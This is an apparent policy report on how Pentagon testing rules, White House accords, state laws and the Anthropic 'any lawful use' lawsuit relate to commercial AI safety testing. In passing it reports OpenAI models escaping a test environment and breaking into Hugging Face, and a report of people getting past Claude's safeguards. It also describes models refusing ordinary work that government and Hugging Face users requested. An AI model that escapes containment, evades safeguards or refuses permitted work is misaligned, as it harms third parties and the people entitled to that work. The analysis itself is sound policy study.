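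A supplier's silence about defense testing is just as hard to interpret. A carmaker that uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox would probably credit IBM, which started it, or the Linux Foundation, which IBM later chose to look after it. The carmaker's engineers might not know that DARPA paid for some of the attacks they were running. The makers of the three medical chatbots might have fixed faults that CDAO's volunteers found and described the fixes as a routine update. A contract or a security classification can also prevent a company from naming the military as the source of a test.

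Older versions of a company's framework could show whether the company added a test only after a defense contract required it, which would be more informative than a search for the Pentagon's name. Investigators would still need to ask the engineers why they made the change, because an attack on a civilian customer that same year could also have prompted it.

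## What else explains the safety testing AI companies do

AI companies were testing their public models for safety before the Pentagon had any testing rule for such models. Their first dangerous-capability tests, external red-teaming and published safety reports date from 2023 or earlier, so defense rules can't have started these practices. The rules might still have kept them going or made them stricter, but several other pressures might have done the same.

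### When the four practices began

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. OpenAI ran early tests of this kind before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside experts probed the model's knowledge of weapons, and a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI said it wanted to understand the risks of releasing the model. In July 2023, Anthropic described more than 150 hours of similar work on biological risks and gave national security as a reason.

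External red-teaming started about a year earlier. In February 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to attack DALL-E 2, its image generator, before a limited release that April. OpenAI was mainly worried about explicit images, harassment and disinformation.

Safety reports grew out of model cards. OpenAI published a card for GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Its longer report on DALL-E 2 in 2022 described what the red team had found. Their stated purpose was to tell users and researchers about each model's limits and risks.

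It is harder to say when incident reporting began. Companies have published occasional accounts of their failures for years. In March 2016, for example, Microsoft apologized for its chatbot Tay and explained that users had exploited a weakness to make it post offensive messages. Lawmakers started regular reporting to governments much more recently, first in the European Union in 2025 and then in California in 2026.

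| Practice | Early example | Closest defense rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | GPT-4, March 2023 | None for chatbots, since the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual excludes generative AI |
| External red-teaming | DALL-E 2, February 2022 | Voluntary toolkit for generative AI, 2024 |
| Published safety reports | GPT-2 model card, 2019 | Model cards in Pentagon test strategies, December 2024 |
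| Incident reporting | Microsoft on Tay, 2016; legal duties from 2025 | Banks-Gillibrand bill, not yet law |

The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines are a possible exception, because they came out three months before OpenAI began recruiting its red team. But they applied only to the unit's own contractors. OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024, so the company was not testing GPT-4 to satisfy a Pentagon customer. Google and Microsoft are less clear cases because both had defense contracts before 2022.

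### The companies' own frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published one that month, and xAI published a draft.

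The four frontier developers that won Pentagon awards in June and July 2025 each already had at least a draft safety framework. Meta had a framework too, though it did not win one of these awards. The Seoul deadline explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks much better than defense contracts do.

It is less clear why the first companies wrote their frameworks. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about dangerous AI for years, so sincere concern is a plausible reason. But a company can also use a framework to reassure customers or argue that it doesn't need stricter regulation.

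A framework doesn't guarantee careful testing, either. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a later New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. After the breach OpenAI said it would release its next model more slowly, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The breach seems to have slowed the company more than its framework had.

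### Testing with government institutes

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that were meant to ensure their products were safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The commitments included external red-teaming, which OpenAI had been doing for more than a year.

The Biden administration then used the Defense Production Act, a defense law but not a purchasing rule, to require developers to report safety test results to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The act dates from the Korean War and gives the president powers over industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement in January 2025. The leading developers kept testing and publishing reports, so the requirement can't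 be sustaining those practices now.

In November 2023, Britain set up an institute to test frontier models, and its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

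The institutes explain why government scientists now examine some models before public release, but not why the companies test their own models, which they were doing before the institutes existed. The American center's independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

### Laws, lawsuits and customers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the code among the existing building blocks for a federal safety framework.

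California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies, but a public finding that one had broken a safety law could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

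AI companies were already publishing safety reports before these laws, but the laws may prevent backsliding. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

xAI provides a useful comparison between European and Pentagon influence. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a safety report, and the Pentagon announced its award to the company five days later. At the end of July xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the European code, and it published a model card for Grok 4 on August 20. The Pentagon evidently didn't insist on a published report before making the award. The European code is a more likely cause, but researchers at rival companies had also criticized xAI publicly in July, and the dates fit that explanation equally well.

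California's incident rule may not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even though a commentator told KQED it was "the first very big example" of an AI escape that harmed a third party. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the breach seems to have caused neither. OpenAI did disclose its role on July 21 and, according to Coleman, brought in three outside organizations to check its findings. But Hugging Face had made the attack public five days earlier, so OpenAI no longer controlled whether the public heard about it.

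More laws are likely. New York and Illinois have advanced similar legislation, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). In September, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI may sincerely want binding rules, but it also has an interest in what those rules say. In its June blueprint, the company asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave it with one set of rules to follow.

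Lawsuits are a growing pressure on AI companies. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." Both date from 2026, so they can explain future caution better than testing that began years earlier. The threat of a lawsuit could also make a company test less, or write less down, because plaintiffs can use its reports of known dangers against it.

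Business customers have reason to pay for some tests but not others. A bank wants a model that gets figures right and protects client data, but it gains little from a test for biological weapons risks. Customer demand is therefore a weak explanation for that kind of testing. Customers may even want weaker safeguards. When Hugging Face investigated a breach, it had to rely on a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

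### Defense expertise without a defense rule

Red-teaming has roots in Cold War military exercises, in which a "red team" played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later borrowed the idea. GAO relates AI red-teaming to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Part of AI companies' method therefore comes from the military, but no defense contract required them to adopt it.

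Defense knowledge also reaches AI companies through people. Anthropic's 2023 work on biological risks relied on Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had advised federal agencies. The nuclear-risk classifier drew on the Energy Department's weapons expertise. In November 2024 the American testing institute formed a task force on national security risks that included CDAO and the NSA. If a CDAO specialist suggested a question for one of the institute's tests, and a developer fixed its public model after the model failed that question, defense expertise would have made a civilian product safer, but contracts and purchasing rules would not show it.

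Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives the NSA, a Pentagon agency, a much larger part in testing public models, including a central role in classified tests of how well they can hack. The government then asks companies for up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

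Participation in the review framework is voluntary, so it isn't a defense requirement either. Companies might still improve a public model to do well in the NSA's tests, but outsiders would have trouble tracing the change to those tests. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

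The Pentagon also learns from the companies. It was paying them to teach it about AI risks, as well as buying their models. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* reports that the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which companies would predict the dangers of future models. The contracts credited the developers with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft." Khlaaf told The Intercept that this claim was dubious.

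### Federal pressure in 2026

The government has forced changes to a public model without buying anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after Amazon reportedly told officials how to get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

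Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Coleman writes that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters against dangerous hacking and to work with officials on security protocols. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. This episode is much better evidence that national security officials changed a civilian product than anything in the Pentagon's testing rules, but the officials' leverage came from export law.

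The government's purchasing power may also have had some effect. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published by Defense One on August 5, carries the summary "tech giants pitch ideas to keep federal contracts flowing." If that describes the companies' motive correctly, they were offering safety measures to protect sales, although no formal testing standard required those measures.

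A proposal to officials isn't yet a change in practice, though. Federal contracts also include sales to civilian agencies, so the Pentagon would be only part of the reason for any change. The companies also had another reason to cooperate, since the Commerce Department had just taken two commercial models offline. The talks would be evidence that defense rules affect commercial AI if a company had applied one of its proposals to its public model and would not have done so without the risk of losing defense work.

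OpenAI's June blueprint proposes a more specific rule that would prohibit agencies from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive government work. This would burden OpenAI relatively little, since it already works with CAISI, and could shut out competitors that don't. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the rule depends on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. The rule might also have little effect on the public, because OpenAI wants evaluators to examine each system as deployed, with its safeguards. A government chatbot could then pass because of filters that the public version lacks.

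In May the administration considered requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That would have been a defense testing requirement with effects far outside the military, but the June order set up the voluntary review instead.

The White House Accord of September 29 is also voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

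The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards are internal, a company could write weak ones and then pass its audit.

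Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the vice chairs of the White House task force that negotiated these dates. His office also runs the board that can waive the Pentagon's testing rules. A senior defense official therefore has some influence over commercial safety practice, but he shares it with officials from several civilian agencies, and the accord doesn't refer to any defense testing standard.

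### How much each cause explains

Companies' own decisions, more than any rule, explain why they started dangerous-capability tests, external red-teaming and safety reports. Summit promises and White House commitments then spread these practices to companies that had been slower to adopt them. European and Californian laws explain most formal incident reporting and probably some of the consistency of safety reports since 2025. The accord is too recent to explain anything except the teams and auditors that companies are now arranging.

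Defense rules explain almost none of these start dates, but they could have led companies to keep or expand tests they were already running. A company might have planned to drop an expensive red-team exercise in 2026, then kept it because a Pentagon customer had asked for the results. The exercise would still date from 2022, and nobody outside the company would know why it had continued. A company might also have expanded a test from 50 questions to 5,000 for a military contract, then used the longer version on its public model. Budgets and old test plans could show either effect, but companies rarely publish them.

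Pressure from government buyers can also work against safety. NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop suppliers that restrict what the government does with their AI, so a company that wants to keep its contracts might offer more testing while placing fewer limits on government use.

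## Who prevails when the military and a supplier disagree

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, overriding suppliers' usage policies. Anthropic refused the term, and the resulting dispute is the best public evidence of how much power each side has over the other.

### The refusal

The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic in fall 2025, while the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its policy for military partners was already looser than the one for civilian customers. For example, it allowed offensive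 hacking.

The first restriction was aimed at systems that pick a target, decide that it meets the rules for an attack and fire without a person involved. It allowed Claude to rank targets for officers to approve, as Claude did in Maven.

On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

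The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic's products were a supply chain risk. On March 4, Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about new contract language for the Pentagon and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organizations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

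### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress sets limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace the officials who command them, but neither controls a company's usage policy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

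Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A captain couldn't do that if enemy aircraft were two minutes from the ship and only software could coordinate its defenses fast enough. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. If eight companies each kept their own list of forbidden uses, the captain would need to know whose model was running before giving an order.

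An incident involving the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also worried Michael. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February deadline that the company had no objection to that use. Even so, an officer might reasonably wonder what would happen if the company did object next time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor keeps control over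 lawful military uses.

Anthropic's case rests partly on reliability. In his emails, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given how serious a mistake might be. He said this judgment came from knowing how the models fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. If a model picked the right target 99 times in 100, it would make ten mistakes in 1,000 proposed targets. Two wrong strikes would go ahead if officers caught eight of those mistakes, and all ten would if nobody checked.

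The other part of Anthropic's case is Amodei's argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." If an agency may lawfully buy location records, read public posts and look up property deeds, an analyst combining them by hand might profile a few people a week, while a model could profile millions. "Any lawful use" would allow this unless a law forbade it, and Congress may take years to pass one.

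Testing could have settled the argument about reliability but not the one about surveillance, since even a perfectly accurate model could be used to watch millions of people. On reliability, the Pentagon could have replied that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests before an autonomous weapon enters service, and that an unreliable model would fail them. That reply is weakened because the directive sets no error rate and the Pentagon's testing manual doesn't cover generative AI. The two sides could also have agreed that Claude would control weapons only after passing a particular test, but Hegseth's term requires only that the use be lawful.

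The restrictions were also weaker than either side's public statements implied, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

### What the lawsuit revealed about testing

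Anthropic sued on March 9, and the case produced one of the most detailed public descriptions of how the Pentagon tests a frontier model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the security of each new version of Claude and evaluate it independently before it is used on military systems. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

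This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could check its product. But the government did not rebut the account and relied on it in its own arguments, so it is good evidence that the Pentagon tested at least one frontier model on its intended uses, which critics had reason to doubt. The account doesn't establish what error rate the Pentagon would accept or whether testers tested Claude on ranking targets before the Iran campaign.

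The feedback could affect commercial AI if Anthropic used it to improve a model that civilians also use, but the court record contains better evidence that the civilian and government versions are separate. The civilian version of Claude has safeguards that monitor conversations in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that only records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

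A similar split appeared at a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to give the agency access that suited its mission and expertise. A company can fix such refusals for one customer without loosening the safeguards for everyone else.

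### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and challenges to each go to a different court. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

| | Defense law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
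| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2-1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the 2010 law targets covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term isn't one. She also found little evidence for the Pentagon's fears. The Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. The government stopped defending that claim because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Hegseth was also supposed to consider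 less drastic measures, but Lin found only boilerplate statements that none were available.

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors. Under her ruling, a supplier that refuses a contract term can still lose its military sales, but the Pentagon can't use this label to punish it further.

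The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this was enough to create a supply chain risk. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so a supplier can create the risk without a bad motive.

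Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch." Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber." He also thought Hegseth could reasonably make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Lin and Katsas disagreed less about the technology than about its implications. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but the Pentagon will eventually want a newer one. If Pentagon testers can find unwanted refusals before installing it, the danger that worried Katsas is small. If they can't, the Pentagon has the same problem with every supplier, since the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

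The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and still won its 2025 award, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin observed that the company had imposed its restrictions for two years without trouble. She gave more weight to Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and to Michael's complaint about its conduct in the press. Because Anthropic announced its refusal publicly, the timing fits both explanations.

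Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without deciding the free speech question. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, which include "sabotage," and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, a defense secretary might be able to label any of these developers a risk.

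*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

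### What each side could lose

The Pentagon threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than its contract was worth. Anthropic stood to earn at most $200 million from its 2025 award, but it told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

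These were Anthropic's own estimates, and Lin temporarily blocked most of the measures on March 26, before their full effect was clear. The D.C. Circuit judges were less worried when they refused to suspend the other designation in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

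The government also narrowed its threat in court. Its lawyers told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and could even use it under a general license to write software for military systems, according to the law firm Wiley in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. However, those assurances concerned the designation that Lin later struck down, so contractors can't be certain that the assurances apply to the one still in force.

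The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Hegseth required the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, although he had just called it a security risk. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for cybersecurity work, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos. The Pentagon could find other chatbots for routine work, but at least one of its agencies apparently still wanted Anthropic's newest model.

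### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept control of its safeguards, along with limits on mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. The contract language OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the limit might not prevent many attacks that Anthropic's would have. The Pentagon can also revise its policy, although OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the company signed. In March, after criticism, OpenAI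 added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's published contract language also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This is a rare public example of a defense testing rule in a chatbot company's contract. But the directive already required the Pentagon to ensure this testing, and citing it doesn't commit OpenAI to run a new test on the public version of ChatGPT.

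Google's terms are less certain because they come from press reports in April rather than a published contract. The agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose, but states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If so, the military can loosen a commercial safeguard in its own version while Google keeps it for the public.

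In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic had lost, so his view needs some discounting. Some people at the other companies did share Anthropic's concerns, though. The D.C. Circuit lists a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

Hegseth got the main thing he wanted from OpenAI and, if the reports are right, from Google. Both companies kept some written limits, but these appear to leave the final decision about lawful use with the government, which may be why the Pentagon accepted them. A limit that mostly repeats existing law barely restricts the military, while Anthropic's limits would have forbidden uses that the law allowed.

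### The White House makes the policy general

In June, NSPM-11 extended much of the Pentagon's position to other national security agencies. It orders agencies to drop suppliers that restrict government use, which rules out the arrangement Anthropic had for two years, when it sold to the military but prohibited a short list of uses.

The memorandum's other main contract rule is that suppliers need approval to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on. If Lin was right about the technology, Claude Gov already met this requirement in practice, because Anthropic couldn't disable or change an installed model and the Pentagon decided when to install the next one.

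OpenAI might find this harder, since it delivers its models through the cloud and says it has full discretion over its safeguards. Requiring officials to approve material changes protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws a tool during a battle, but it could also delay a repair. Suppose OpenAI's engineers discover a prompt that defeats a filter, and they fix the public ChatGPT within an hour. If officials count the fix as a material change, OpenAI would need their approval before making it in the military version, and for a while the public might have the safer product.

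### Limits on use and demands for tests

The dispute gave Anthropic no direct reason to change its civilian rules. The two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed were in the policy for military partners, so the company could have dropped both without changing the terms for civilian customers.

Other companies had loosened their public policies before the dispute. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both changes made defense work easier, and the companies may have made them partly in the hope of winning such work. The changes were too early to be a response to Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, and neither concerned how the companies test their models.

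In his ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth used his strongest threats to remove limits on use that were stricter than the military's own. The ultimatum was not about testing either. He did not ask for an independent trial or for training data, and at the February 24 meeting he did not say that the company's models were unsafe or insecure. The ultimatum counts against the idea that the Pentagon raises suppliers' standards, at least for limits on use, but it reveals little about what would happen if the Pentagon demanded a difficult test. A supplier would be more likely to object to the test's cost or to revealing its secrets than to object on grounds of conscience, and officials could compromise by paying for the test or promising confidentiality.

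The politics were also unusual. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked the company because it supported AI regulation and did not support Trump. A supplier on better terms with the White House might have negotiated a narrow exception in private. Michael still seemed to think a deal was possible the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk.
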